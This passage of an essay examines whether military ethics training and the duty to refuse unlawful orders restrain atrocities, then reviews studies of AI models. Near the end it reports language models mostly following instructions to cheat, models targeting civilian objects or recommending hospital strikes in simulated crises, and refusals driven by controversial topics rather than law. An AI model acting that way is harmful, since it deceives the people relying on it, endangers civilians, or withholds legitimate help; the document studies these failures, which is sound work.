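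Most of their evidence on state armies came from Andrew Bell, a political scientist who studied 409 Australian and 1,030 Philippine soldiers through surveys and interviews. In one experiment, he asked Australian soldiers to advise their commander on whether to attack an important bomb-maker in a residential area, where civilian casualties were likely. One version of the question gave no further information, a second added that the unit's legal officer thought the attack would violate international humanitarian law, a third added that most of the unit thought it unethical, and a fourth included both statements. Soldiers rated their support for the mission on a five-point scale.

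Officers gave more weight than enlisted soldiers did to both the legal advice and the unit's opinion, and the two together had the largest effect on officers. Terry and McQuinn published the results as a graph without exact figures, so it is hard to tell how large the effects were.

A second experiment varied whether 25, 50 or 75 percent of a soldier's comrades held a given view of an attack that would cause heavy civilian casualties. In both armies, the comrades' opinion moved soldiers toward restraint, but the effect diminished once half of the group held that opinion. Terry and McQuinn conclude that trainers do not have to win over a whole unit, since half of it or fewer can influence the rest.

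The surveys and interviews also suggested which kinds of influence are strongest:

- Soldiers feared punishment under their own country's law, including military law, much more than punishment under "IHL" as such.
- Informal norms and "army values" influenced them more than the threat of punishment did.
- Junior sergeants and corporals had the greatest influence on junior soldiers.
- Soldiers in both armies gave poor ratings to training by military lawyers, whom they saw as generalists without combat experience. They preferred instructors who could describe dilemmas they had faced themselves.

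The experiments can show what changed soldiers' answers, because only the information added to the question differed. But they tested reactions to a lawyer's advice and to comrades' opinions, not the effect of training. The surveys found that soldiers with more IHL training had adopted norms of restraint more fully, but soldiers who already cared about the law may have sought out more training or remembered it better. In both the experiments and the surveys, soldiers answered questions about an imaginary attack, when they had time to think and were not under fire.

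During a week-long exercise at Australia's Royal Military College, army instructors deprived cadets of sleep and food and then tried to draw them into simulated unlawful acts. Many cadets went along. They were shocked to hear anonymized recordings of themselves, and said the experience had taught them more than any other about the need for a strong moral compass. The college has since made training under stress part of its ethics program.

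Norwegian researchers reported a similar result in 2001. They kept 44 cadets awake for most of a week and then ordered them to attack a camp, which the cadets expected to contain dummies. The camp held live people, who began to move around before the order to fire. The instructors had secretly disabled the weapons. Twenty-six cadets tried to shoot, and over half of them said afterward that they had noticed nothing unusual. Of the 18 who held their fire, 16 had seen that the targets were alive, but only one tried to warn the others. The cadets had at least two years of military training and service, and most would surely have given the right answer on a questionnaire.

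### The combatant's trilemma

Bell (2022), in *Combatant socialization and norms of restraint*, asked soldiers what they would give up to protect civilians. He describes a "combatant's trilemma" between military advantage, the safety of one's own force and the protection of civilians. Asking soldiers only whether they want to protect civilians reveals little, because almost all of them will say yes.

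Ratner's *How to Train Your Dragoon* gives the example of an enemy outpost next to a civilian house. A unit can call in an air strike, which destroys the outpost and keeps its soldiers safe but may kill the family next door. It can send soldiers in to fight at close quarters, which protects the family but endangers the soldiers. Or it can leave the outpost alone, in which case nobody is hurt but the enemy remains.

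Bell surveyed 1,126 trainees in three programs that produce US Army officers. The Military Academy at West Point takes four years and gives the most training in norms of restraint. The Reserve Officers' Training Corps (ROTC) trains students part-time at civilian universities, and Officer Candidate School lasts about three months. All three teach the same norms. Bell surveyed trainees at either the beginning or the end of their program, and he surveyed civilian students for comparison.

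His statements made respondents choose between protecting civilians and protecting the mission or their fellow soldiers. One was that it is justifiable to kill a civilian intentionally when necessary to accomplish the mission, and another was that it is justifiable when necessary to save a soldier's life. The rule of distinction forbids both kinds of killing. A third statement concerned a lawful choice, whether respondents would risk their own unit's safety to limit "collateral damage" deaths.

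New cadets tended to reject killing a civilian for the mission but to accept it to save a soldier. By their final year, West Point cadets had moved toward protecting civilians on all three statements and rejected killing a civilian to save a soldier. ROTC cadets also became less willing to kill a civilian for the mission, though the change was smaller than at West Point. Their view on killing a civilian to save a soldier did not change, and after up to four years of training they still leaned slightly toward accepting this act, which is a war crime under the law. Civilian students' answers stayed the same throughout, so growing older at university does not explain the change among cadets.

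Concern for comrades' lives was thus the hardest consideration to outweigh. Bell concludes that it may take intensive socialization to shift soldiers' priority from protecting their own force to protecting civilians. The ICRC's *Military Training in International Humanitarian Law* likewise reports that concern for the force and for military advantage works against restraint.

Bell found that first-year cadets at West Point and in ROTC had the same demographic profile and gave similar answers on the trilemma, which is some evidence that West Point does not simply attract a different type of person. But people who choose four years of military life may still be more receptive to its teaching. Bell also compared first-year cadets with a different group of final-year cadets, so if cadets who cared less about the rules were more likely to drop out, the final-year group would look better even if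 nobody had changed their mind.

It is also unclear which part of the West Point experience matters. In his journal article, Bell did not think the extra law classes explained the shift and credited the intensity of socialization as a whole. Graduates he interviewed spoke about ethics simulations, discussions of leaders' dilemmas and time spent with combat veterans. Politics matters too. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed cadets in 12 ROTC battalions and found that those who leaned Democratic generally put more weight on protecting civilians than those who leaned Republican. Training only partly closed the gap, so a professional identity does not entirely replace the values a recruit already has.

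Some military training may even weaken ethical restraint. The US Marine Corps has a program that combines martial arts with discussions of ethics. Siedlik and colleagues surveyed 55 new Marines over six weeks of training that included this program, and found that they became more willing to act unethically and to excuse unethical acts by others. The study was small and could not separate the program's effects from those of the rest of the training, but it is a reason not to assume that a program helps because it is called ethics training.

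### What veterans remember

To see whether officers carried these attitudes into war, Bell asked US Army veterans of Iraq and Afghanistan about the officers who had led their units. Veterans reported that West Point graduates enforced IHL rules more often than other officers did. They also rated West Point graduates higher on promoting ethical values and giving priority to civilians, but these differences were not statistically significant, which Bell attributes to the sample size. West Point graduates were no stricter than other officers about rules unrelated to IHL, which suggests that they had learned something specific about restraint and were not just stricter in general.

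Bell also asked whether the unit's leader had told soldiers that protecting civilians was the right thing to do or part of "who we are as American soldiers". Veterans who agreed that their leader had said this were much more likely to say that their unit had made protecting civilians a priority. The relationship held when Bell took account of unit discipline, enemy threat, time under fire, population density, morale and the year of deployment.

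This evidence is limited because each veteran answered both questions. Veterans who are proud of their old unit will probably remember a principled leader and considerate comrades, whether or not the leader made the comrades considerate. Their answers also describe the unit's priorities, not the number of civilians it harmed.

### Ethics training for a brigade in Iraq

The best study of an actual training program grew out of the response to the Haditha massacre of November 2005, in which US Marines killed 24 civilians in an Iraqi town. After the massacre, the American commander in Iraq asked the Army teams that surveyed the mental health of deployed troops to include questions about battlefield ethics. In 2006, 37 percent of the soldiers surveyed admitted insulting or cursing noncombatants, 13 percent admitted damaging or destroying property without need, and 6 percent admitted needlessly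 hitting or kicking a noncombatant. Only 44 percent said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. The 2007 results were similar. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used these surveys to argue that machines could behave better than soldiers.

After the 2007 survey, the general commanding a division in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under him. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues describe the program and its results in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (*The Lancet*, 2011). Soldiers had complained about PowerPoint briefings and wanted to hear from their own leaders, so the training team built short discussions around scenes from war films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. In one scene, a unit searches a village just after a firefight. Leaders at each level taught their direct subordinates, down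 to the most junior soldiers. Each session took 60 to 90 minutes and followed a script, but leaders could relate it to their unit's situation.

Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. For the period before the training, they used the answers that 397 of its soldiers gave in the 2007 mental health survey, three to four months into a 15-month deployment. The training took place between December 2007 and January 2008. About three months later, the researchers asked 500 randomly selected soldiers from the brigade the same questions, and 421 agreed to answer. Both surveys were anonymous.

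| Soldiers who reported | All units surveyed, 2006 (1,320 soldiers) | All units surveyed, 2007 (2,195) | Brigade before training (397) | Brigade after training (421) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulting or cursing noncombatants | 37% | 34% | 29.7% | 20.7% |
| Needlessly damaging or destroying property | 13% | 14% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Needlessly hitting or kicking a noncombatant | 6% | 6% | 6.1% | 3.3% |
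| That they would report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant | 36% | 34% | 36.0% | 58.9% |
| That they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 44% | 41% | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The largest change in behavior was the drop in property damage, from 54 soldiers to 21. The share of soldiers who had seen a member of their unit brutalize or mistreat a noncombatant also fell, from 8.6 to 2.9 percent. This result deserves more weight because soldiers have less reason to hide what someone else did. The fall in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, was not statistically significant, and neither were the small declines in reports that the unit modified or ignored the rules of engagement. So the evidence is strongest for insults and property damage and weakest for violence against people.

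Warner and colleagues could not run an experiment in the middle of a war, so they had no untrained comparison group, and something other than the training may have caused the improvement. They argue that soldiers' conduct usually gets worse with time, and they cite an analysis of the 2007 survey in which soldiers who had been in Iraq longer behaved worse and were less willing to report comrades. An improvement late in a long deployment therefore looks unusual.

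However, violence in Iraq fell sharply between the summer of 2007 and the spring of 2008, and the study found that exposure to combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. Each extra point on its 0-to-45 scale of combat exposure raised by about 7% the odds that a soldier had needlessly damaged property or hit someone. Soldiers who spent more than 20 hours a week outside the base averaged 19 points and the rest averaged 8, a difference that roughly doubles the odds. Post-traumatic stress, often blamed for such behavior, did not predict it once the researchers took combat into account.

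The surveys do not show whether the brigade saw less combat after the training. Soldiers were asked about their experiences during the whole deployment. Half reported in the first survey that they had been attacked or ambushed, and 51 percent did in the second, more than six months later. If they answered for the whole deployment, the later months must have been fairly quiet, and that alone could have improved conduct. If they answered only for the previous three months, as they did for the questions on conduct, the fighting had continued at about the same level and the training deserves more of the credit.

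Soldiers may also have learned which answers their leaders wanted. Warner and colleagues think this unlikely because the surveys were anonymous and came months after the training. This possible bias is a bigger problem for the questions about reporting a comrade than for those about what soldiers had done, because soldiers could say they would report someone without having to do it. The surveys may also have understated the training's benefits, because they asked about "unnecessary" damage and trained soldiers may have become stricter about what they considered necessary.

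Even after the training, about a third of the soldiers did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person, though they may still have been willing to intervene. Therrien and Messervey analyzed Canadian surveys from Afghanistan between 2008 and 2010, which asked about intervening as well as reporting. Depending on the task force, 73 to 92 percent of soldiers said they might or would report mistreatment of noncombatants, and 85 to 97 percent said they might or would intervene to stop it. These figures are not directly comparable with the American ones because the Canadian wording was looser, but they suggest that many soldiers find it easier to stop a friend than to inform on one. Intervening can also save the victim, which a report usually comes too late to do.

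Nobody knows how long the effects lasted. Swiss researchers gave officers five days of training in moral decisions. Six months later, the officers' skills were still better, but not as good as at the end of the course.

### Evidence from measured harm

The surveys do not show how many civilians the soldiers harmed. Colin Kahl's *In the Crossfire or the Crosshairs?* (2007) tried to assess the conduct of the whole US force in Iraq. Kahl, a political scientist who later became the Pentagon's policy chief, argued that American forces had respected noncombatant immunity better than critics believed, and that they improved as the military responded to real and perceived violations. He attributed this to a norm that the military had absorbed into its culture, especially after the Vietnam War. He described an "annihilation-restraint paradox" in that culture, a commitment to using overwhelming force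 within the law. In his account, the emphasis on restraint explains why US operations caused few civilian casualties by historical standards, and the emphasis on overwhelming force helps explain why casualties were still probably higher than they had to be.

The comparison with earlier wars is weak evidence that better norms protected civilians. Between Vietnam and Iraq the United States also acquired far more precise weapons, which could have reduced civilian deaths without any change in norms, and it faced a different enemy on different terrain. The improvement during the Iraq war is more convincing because weapons changed less over those few years, but new orders from commanders could have produced it without changing what ordinary soldiers believed.

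Terry and McQuinn cite another analysis by Bell, who used conflict data from Iraq and Afghanistan to compare US units. Units whose officers had received more intensive training in norms of restraint appeared to use less violence against civilians, even when he controlled for the officers' ability to lead in combat. This is more direct evidence for the first premise than any survey of attitudes. But armies do not assign officers to units at random, so the better-trained officers may have served in easier places.

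A more recent study, *Civilian Harm and Military Legitimacy in War* (Krick, Petkun and Revkin, 2023), uses residents' accounts and satellite images to examine the battle to drive the Islamic State group out of Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city. The battle killed at least 11,000 civilians. Iraqi forces and their American-led allies first retook the half of the city east of the Tigris River. Iraq's Counter-Terrorism Service, an elite force trained by the United States, led that phase. It fought from house to house with little air support, under instructions to minimize civilian casualties, and 75 percent of its fighters became casualties.

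After a three-week pause, the approach changed. The Iraqi Federal Police, a poorly trained force with a record of abuses, led the ground attack on the western half. The US Leahy Law barred American assistance to them on human rights grounds. One police officer told the researchers he had received no instructions on whom to shoot. The coalition also relied much more on air strikes and artillery and loosened its rules of engagement.

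Krick and colleagues surveyed 1,458 residents in 2018 and compared satellite images of buildings from before and after the battle. Civilians in the west suffered significantly more harm and destruction than those in otherwise similar neighborhoods in the east. They also rated the forces that retook the city 9 to 15 percent less legitimate, and this gap remained even between households that had suffered similar harm.

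The result would be expected if professional training protects civilians, but it cannot isolate the effect of training because the troops, weapons and rules of engagement all changed at once, and the streets in parts of the west were narrower. Krick and colleagues therefore do not call it a natural experiment. Much of the additional destruction may have come from bombs, and the character of the soldiers on the ground had little influence on those.

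Mosul also shows that even a force fully committed to restraint can be unable to sustain it through a long battle. The Counter-Terrorism Service put its own troops at greater risk to protect civilians, as one option in Bell's trilemma requires, and by the second phase it had lost too many fighters to continue in the same way. The shortage of elite troops was one reason for the switch to heavier weapons.

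Joyce (2021), in *Mixed Messages*, observes that foreign militaries trained by the United States often fail to follow the norms it teaches. Other scholars blame too little training or a clash of interests between the United States and the country whose forces it trains. Joyce points out that the norms can conflict, because the United States teaches foreign soldiers both to respect human rights and to defer to civilian authority. If a government orders its army to fire on peaceful protesters, soldiers cannot follow both norms.

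### How far the evidence supports the first premise

The first premise was that professional norms have reduced atrocities. There is good evidence from several armies that training can change soldiers' attitudes, but weaker evidence that it changes their behavior. The best support comes from the Iraq brigade, where fewer soldiers reported committing misconduct or witnessing abuse after training, but there was no control group. Bell's conflict data and the Mosul study also support the premise, though each has a plausible alternative explanation. No study described here measured the effect of training on murder, which is too rare and too well hidden for a survey of a few hundred soldiers to detect.

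Most of these studies also concern misconduct by soldiers on the ground, whereas many civilians die in attacks that commanders approve as lawful. The monitoring group Airwars has corroborated evidence of between 8,252 and 13,157 civilian deaths from coalition air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Teaching soldiers not to abuse detainees does not protect civilians near a target. Training that changes how officers resolve the trilemma might, but Bell found attitudes hardest to change in that area.

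An army could get much better evidence by introducing a program one brigade at a time, in random order, and comparing independent records of civilian harm in the areas where trained and untrained brigades operate. The US Army has instead made the effect of training harder to study. In 2025 it let commanders decide whether operational units receive law-of-war training, according to Task & Purpose's *Here is the training that the Army says is no longer mandatory*. The change was part of a cut in mandatory training subjects, from 27 to 16 according to Military Times' *Army slashes mandatory training requirements with regulation update* (2025), or from 24 to 17 according to the U.S. Army's *Army streamlines training requirements to enhance warfighting readiness* (2025). No Army office is specifically assigned to track the effects. Commanders who care about the law will probably keep the training,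 so any later comparison between units will mix the effect of training with the effect of having such a commander.

The loss may be small where the training was an online module, since the studies attribute the benefit to discussion with respected leaders rather than hours of instruction. It could be serious in units whose leaders never raise the subject.

The first premise is probably true of opportunistic violence, at least where leaders whom soldiers respect teach and practice restraint. The size of the effect is unknown. These studies provide almost no support for the premise when violence is ordered, because they examined soldiers whose commanders wanted them to spare civilians. When a commander wants civilians harmed, the same norms hold only if soldiers will disobey.

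## Refusing unlawful orders

An army whose members obeyed only the orders they agreed with could not fight, so military law makes disobedience a crime. The main exception is that a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, one that any soldier would recognize as a crime. The ICRC treats this duty as customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have signed. A soldier who carries out such an order cannot use it as a defense in court.

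### Why the threshold is high

The best-known statement of the rule comes from an Israeli court's ruling on the killings at Kafr Qasim. On October 29, 1956, as Israel went to war with Egypt, its Border Police imposed a curfew on Arab villages near the Jordanian border and brought it forward to 5 p.m. Many villagers were already working in the fields and had no way of knowing. The battalion commander, Shmuel Melinki, told his officers to shoot anyone out after curfew. When one of them asked about people coming home from work, he replied with an Arabic phrase that means "God have mercy on them". The police at Kafr Qasim stopped the returning workers and killed nearly 50 people, many of them women and children. Most platoon commanders in the neighboring villages had the same order but let the workers go home.

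A military court convicted eight men. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote in 1958 that a manifestly unlawful order has a warning flying above it "like a black flag". He meant illegality that anyone can see, rather than a defect that only a lawyer would find. All eight men were free by early 1960, and the brigade commander paid a token fine.

Courts keep the threshold for refusing orders high because soldiers rarely know enough to judge them. A pilot ordered to bomb a warehouse cannot check the intelligence that it holds rockets. Obedience also protects civilians when officers are more restrained than their soldiers. Grimal and Pollard (2021) note in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders* that the Union army's code of 1863 let an officer kill a soldier on the spot for disobeying an order to stop committing a violent crime.

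American military law protects soldiers who obey doubtful orders more than those who refuse them. Under the military's trial manual, following orders is a defense unless the accused knew that the order was unlawful or a person of "ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Soldiers who refuse a doubtful order have no such protection, because American courts presume that an order is lawful and decide the question only afterward. In the 1970s, a draft of the Additional Protocol barred punishment for refusing to commit a grave breach of the Geneva Conventions, but the article failed to win the two-thirds majority it needed.

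Some countries give soldiers more freedom to refuse orders than others do. American, British and Philippine doctrine instructs soldiers to distinguish lawful orders from unlawful ones but gives little further guidance. German doctrine, written in reaction to the unconditional oath that soldiers swore to Hitler, instructs them not to carry out an order that violates human dignity or is of no use for service. Grimal and Pollard illustrate the difference with two officers who thought the Iraq war was illegal. Lieutenant Ehren Watada refused to deploy in 2006, could not get an American court to consider whether the war was lawful, and left the army with an "other than honorable" discharge. A German major refused to work on a software project that might have supported the same war. In 2005 Germany's Federal Administrative Court upheld his freedom of conscience, and he could ask for other work.

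In the same book that grounds restraint in honor, Osiel argues for lowering the threshold at which soldiers must refuse an order. He thinks the black flag test covers too few real cases. Many atrocities begin with a vague order, a hint or a commander's silence, and a soldier who has learned to refuse only the most obvious crimes has little reason to think about the rest. Osiel would excuse a soldier who obeyed an unlawful order only if the mistake was reasonable in the circumstances. He thinks armies can adopt this standard because they already expect junior soldiers to use their own judgment and rely less on automatic obedience than they once did.

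The objection is that a reasonableness test leaves frightened 20-year-olds to guess how a court will judge them years later, and some will hesitate over lawful orders that their comrades' lives depend on. Osiel's proposal also puts more of the legal risk on the least powerful person in the chain of command. Still, the officers who let the farm workers pass in 1956 did roughly what he has in mind, asking what the order could sensibly be for and applying it accordingly.

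### My Lai

On March 16, 1968, about 100 American soldiers of Charlie Company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai expecting to fight an enemy battalion. They met no resistance and killed 347 people by the US Army's count, or 504 by Vietnam's. Most were women, children and old men, so the duty to refuse unlawful orders clearly applied.

Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to shoot villagers they had herded together, and joined in the shooting. Paul Meadlo obeyed, crying as he fired. Harry Stanley, James Dursi and Robert Maples refused, but did not stop the others from shooting. Some other soldiers kept their rifles down. Army investigators later found evidence that about 30 members of the company had committed murder, rape or other serious crimes. Nobody has a reliable count of how many fired, avoided firing or never received a direct order.

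Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot from outside Charlie Company, intervened in its killing of villagers at My Lai. He saw bodies piled in a ditch and American soldiers closing in on villagers hiding in a bunker. He landed between them and told his crewmen, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers. He then persuaded the pilots of two gunships to fly the villagers out. Andreotta climbed into the ditch and brought out a child who was still alive. Thompson reported the killing when he got back to base, and commanders told Charlie Company to stop.

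Thompson had the same legal duty as the riflemen but was in a much better position to act on it. He could see the whole village, had a radio and machine guns, and did not have to patrol the next day with the men he was confronting. Manekin's Israeli units and the Australian patrols suggest that this last advantage matters a lot.

Officers of the division covered up the massacre for more than a year. Calley, the only man convicted of the killings, argued that he had followed orders. The highest American military court rejected his appeal in 1973, holding that a person of ordinary understanding would have known the order was unlawful. He spent about three years in confinement, mostly in his apartment. The chairman of the House Armed Services Committee tried to have Thompson prosecuted for aiming at Americans. The army did not give the crew medals for what they had done until 1998.

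Accounts of My Lai often turn to Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. In one version, 26 of 40 men obeyed an experimenter to the end, giving a stranger what appeared to be severe electric shocks. Later work has weakened the lesson that people simply obey. Gina Perry found in the archives that the experimenter often went off script and that many participants doubted the shocks were real, and the psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that those who continued believed in the scientific project. In a less famous version that is more useful here, two actors posing as participants refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 men continued to the end.

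### How often soldiers refuse, and why a few can matter

Nobody knows how often soldiers refuse unlawful orders. An army usually records a refusal only if it punishes the soldier, and many soldiers refuse by delaying, aiming badly on purpose or pretending to misunderstand. The available evidence suggests that open refusal is uncommon. Brereton found no Australian subordinate who had objected to an order to kill a prisoner, and at most a fifth of the men assigned to the shootings at Józefów avoided taking part.

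Fear of punishment explains less of the obedience to unlawful orders than one might expect. The historian David Kitterman collected 85 cases of Germans who refused to kill civilians or prisoners during the Second World War. He found no proven case in which someone was killed for refusing, and more than half suffered no penalty at all. Because his sample includes only documented refusals, it cannot show how others who refused would have fared, but it undercuts the common postwar claim that refusal meant death.

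Rare refusals can still restrain commanders, because a large crime needs many participants. Suppose each soldier has a 2 percent chance of refusing and exposing an unlawful order, independently of the others. If the order needs three people, the chance that at least one refuses is about 6 percent. If it needs 100 people, the chance is about 87 percent. A commander who expects to be held accountable for the crime therefore has much more reason to worry about the larger operation.

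The calculation assumes that soldiers decide independently, but they watch each other, as Milgram's participants did. Refusals therefore cluster, and a commander can pick a unit in which nobody will refuse. A refusal also has to block the order or reach someone who will act on it. Refusing changes little if the commander can give the job to another soldier, as Calley could.

Sometimes one person's refusal can stop an attack. In January 2003, after suicide bombers killed 23 people in Tel Aviv, Israeli commanders planned to bomb a building in Gaza that belonged to the Palestinian movement Fatah while people were inside, whoever they were. A lieutenant in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, was supposed to report when the building was occupied. He thought the order manifestly unlawful and withheld the report, and the strike did not go ahead. Ronen Bergman, who tells the story in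 *Rise and Kill First* (2018), writes that the army removed the lieutenant from his post but did not prosecute him. Software can now monitor a building and report that people are inside.

Commanders have also looked for ways to kill that put less strain on the killers. In August 1941 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, watched a mass shooting near Minsk and was shaken by it. Historians see the strain on the shooters as one reason why the SS turned to gas, which needed fewer men and kept them further from the victims. Most of the shooters did not refuse their orders, but their leaders took their reluctance into account and found a technical way to reduce it.

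### Soldiers and crowds

Armies hesitate most often when ordered to fire on their own citizens. In February 1986 crowds in Manila surrounded two camps where Philippine troops had mutinied against President Ferdinand Marcos. Marcos's commanders ordered a marine colonel, Braulio Balbas, to shell one of the camps. Balbas had his guns in range, but he stalled with excuses about maps and positions and never fired. Marcos fled the next day. In Beijing in 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, the commander of the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters. The army had more than two weeks to replace him, and his formation marched into the city with the others. Soldiers killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more, and Xu went to prison. Balbas's refusal worked partly because he controlled the guns when the order came, and partly because much of the armed forces was already changing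 sides.

In Liberia, Joyce tested whether training makes such refusals more likely. Soldiers there had already faced a conflict between human rights and obedience to civilian leaders. In April 1979, President William Tolbert personally ordered soldiers to fire on people protesting a rise in the price of rice. The soldiers obeyed, and more than 40 protesters died. The United States had by then been training Liberia's army for 18 years.

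After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States built the country a new army and stressed respect for human rights and obedience to civilian authority in its training. Joyce surveyed the soldiers and asked some of them to imagine that a politician had told the army to crush demonstrations by force. These soldiers were less willing to choose between the two norms and more concerned with keeping the army together. Soldiers with more American training supported both norms most strongly when the norms did not conflict. When the scenario made them conflict, these soldiers were less willing to put human rights first, and their support for democratic norms fell further.

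Joyce calls the evidence preliminary. It concerns attitudes in one small army, and soldiers who received more training may have already differed from the rest. Still, it suggests that soldiers who have learned both lessons well may find it hardest to choose between them.

### The American dispute over illegal orders

In September 2025 American forces began destroying boats in the Caribbean, and later the Pacific, that the Trump administration said were carrying drugs. By the end of the year they had killed more than 100 people. The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which would make the crews lawful targets. Many law-of-war specialists say the crews are criminal suspects and that killing them on sight is illegal. The *Washington Post* reported in November that during the first attack the force had struck a second time and killed two survivors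 clinging to the wreckage. Officials said the second strike was aimed at the boat. The Pentagon's own law-of-war manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order.

That month Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and five other Democratic lawmakers with military or intelligence backgrounds released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. They did not specify which orders they meant (Good Morning America, 2026). Trump called the video seditious. Hegseth censured Kelly and began proceedings that could reduce his retirement rank and pay. Federal prosecutors sought an indictment, but a grand jury refused to issue one.

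On February 12, 2026, Judge Richard Leon blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly, writing that it had "trampled on" his freedom of speech (Michigan Public, 2026). The government appealed. It relied mainly on *Parker v. Levy*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision that upheld the imprisonment of an officer who had urged soldiers to disobey deployment orders during the Vietnam War. The dispute in court was whether the reasoning in that decision extends to retired officers (Reason, 2026).

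Most of the three-judge panel seemed ready to rule for Kelly at the appeal hearing on May 7, 2026, Cole (2026) reported in *Appeals court appears poised to reject Hegseth's bid to punish Mark Kelly*. Judge Nina Pillard said that the Naval Academy teaches every cadet the same lesson. Judge Florence Pan indicated that the panel might uphold Leon's ruling without deciding how much protection retired officers' speech has in general, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*.

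Kelly's case is about a retired officer's right to speak, so even a complete victory would not settle whether a serving drone operator should fire on a boat. Whether the country is at war with drug cartels resembles the question that Watada could not raise in court, and an operator who refused to strike on that ground would probably lose. An order to kill men hanging on to a wreck is much closer to Halevy's black flag. The lawmakers stated the law correctly, but they left service members to work out that difference for themselves, with their careers at stake.

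### Could a machine refuse?

A machine does not need a conscience to refuse in the sense that matters here. It needs only to hold back from an attack because the attack is unlawful, even though someone with authority has ordered it. Grimal and Pollard argue that future machines should be able to do this, and that the duty to take precautions may oblige armies to use them. Ronald Arkin has proposed a similar built-in rule checker. In their scheme every order passes through four stages:

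1. The machine checks that the order is authentic.
2. It checks distinction, proportionality and precautions, and keeps rechecking them as the situation changes.
3. It checks the order against other treaties, customary law and the force's rules of engagement. At this stage it also looks for signs that the person giving the order is acting out of revenge or fear.
4. It either lets the order proceed or refuses. A refusal can be a warning that still lets the person give a similar order, a rejection of that one order, or a rejection that also blocks similar orders.

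They apply the scheme to cases ranging from a dogfight to a nuclear launch. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. They suggest that a machine might have detected the civilian identification signal and stopped the missile launch. If a government rewrote its doctrine to permit torture, as the United States did under George W. Bush, they want the machine to follow the treaties over the doctrine and refuse.

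The scheme is attractive because a machine has no career, no friends in the patrol and no fear of a court martial, so most of the pressures that silenced the Australian troopers would not affect it. If the machine can only veto attacks, a malfunction would also do limited harm to civilians, although a wrongful veto could get soldiers killed. The weakness is in the second stage, which assumes that software can judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive. Whether to delegate that judgment to machines is the question in dispute. Grimal and Pollard think the machine can make it because people and objects "can ultimately be assigned values", a premise that many lawyers would reject.

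They discuss another difficulty mostly in footnotes. They expect each state to program the test to fit its own practice, so an army with a narrow duty to refuse would build a machine with an equally narrow duty. They also acknowledge that some states may want such machines for the opposite purpose, to make sure subordinates follow orders closely.

### What happens when people delegate wrongdoing

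Experiments on cheating give some idea of how people behave when they give orders to machines. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people reported a die roll and earned more money for reporting higher numbers.

When participants reported the rolls themselves, about 95 percent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, about three quarters were honest. Other participants gave the machine only a general goal, on a scale from accuracy to profit, and more than 80 percent chose a setting that produced some cheating. They could get the dishonest result without asking for it. A commander who gives a weapon an objective and a deadline could likewise get an unlawful result without ordering it, which is close to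 the vague order that worries Osiel.

The experimenters also gave human and machine agents written instructions to be completely dishonest. Fewer than half of the humans complied, while the language models mostly did. Adding warnings to the models' instructions reduced the cheating but usually did not eliminate it, and the most effective warning was an explicit ban on the specific act. Lying about dice for small sums is very different from killing, and developers train models to refuse violent requests much more firmly than petty fraud. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine will refuse whatever a decent person would.

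### Tests on the law of war

Several groups have tested language models on the law of war, and the models do well when a request is obviously illegal. In *From Rogue to Safe AI*, Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025) tested eight models on 322 prompts that violate the ICRC's 161 rules of customary humanitarian law, such as a request for the best way to terrorize a population into submission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every prompt, and most of the others refused more than 90 percent. Mistral Large had the lowest refusal rate, at 89 percent. The models refused less often when requests used technical language or asked for computer code.

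The orders in that test were all obviously unlawful. A real unlawful order is more likely to arrive as a set of coordinates, and it may not mention civilians. Models do much worse when they have to choose targets themselves. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which three models acted as military decision-makers. All three targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 percent.

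*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, asking each for a course of action. Compliance with legal constraints ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Models broke the law mainly because they failed to recognize that a legal constraint applied, and the small ones often recommended strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing the small models to save memory reduced compliance further, to 7.5 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. A weapon that must work without a connection to a data center may have to rely on a small, compressed model.

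A model's readiness to refuse said little about its respect for the law:

| Model | Scenarios refused | Legal constraints respected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.4% | 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5% | 31.0% |

The three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. This looks more like caution about controversial subjects than legal judgment. Three of the tested models also did the grading, using checklists written by military lawyers, so the scores need some care. The ranking of the large models is less secure than the gap between large and small ones.

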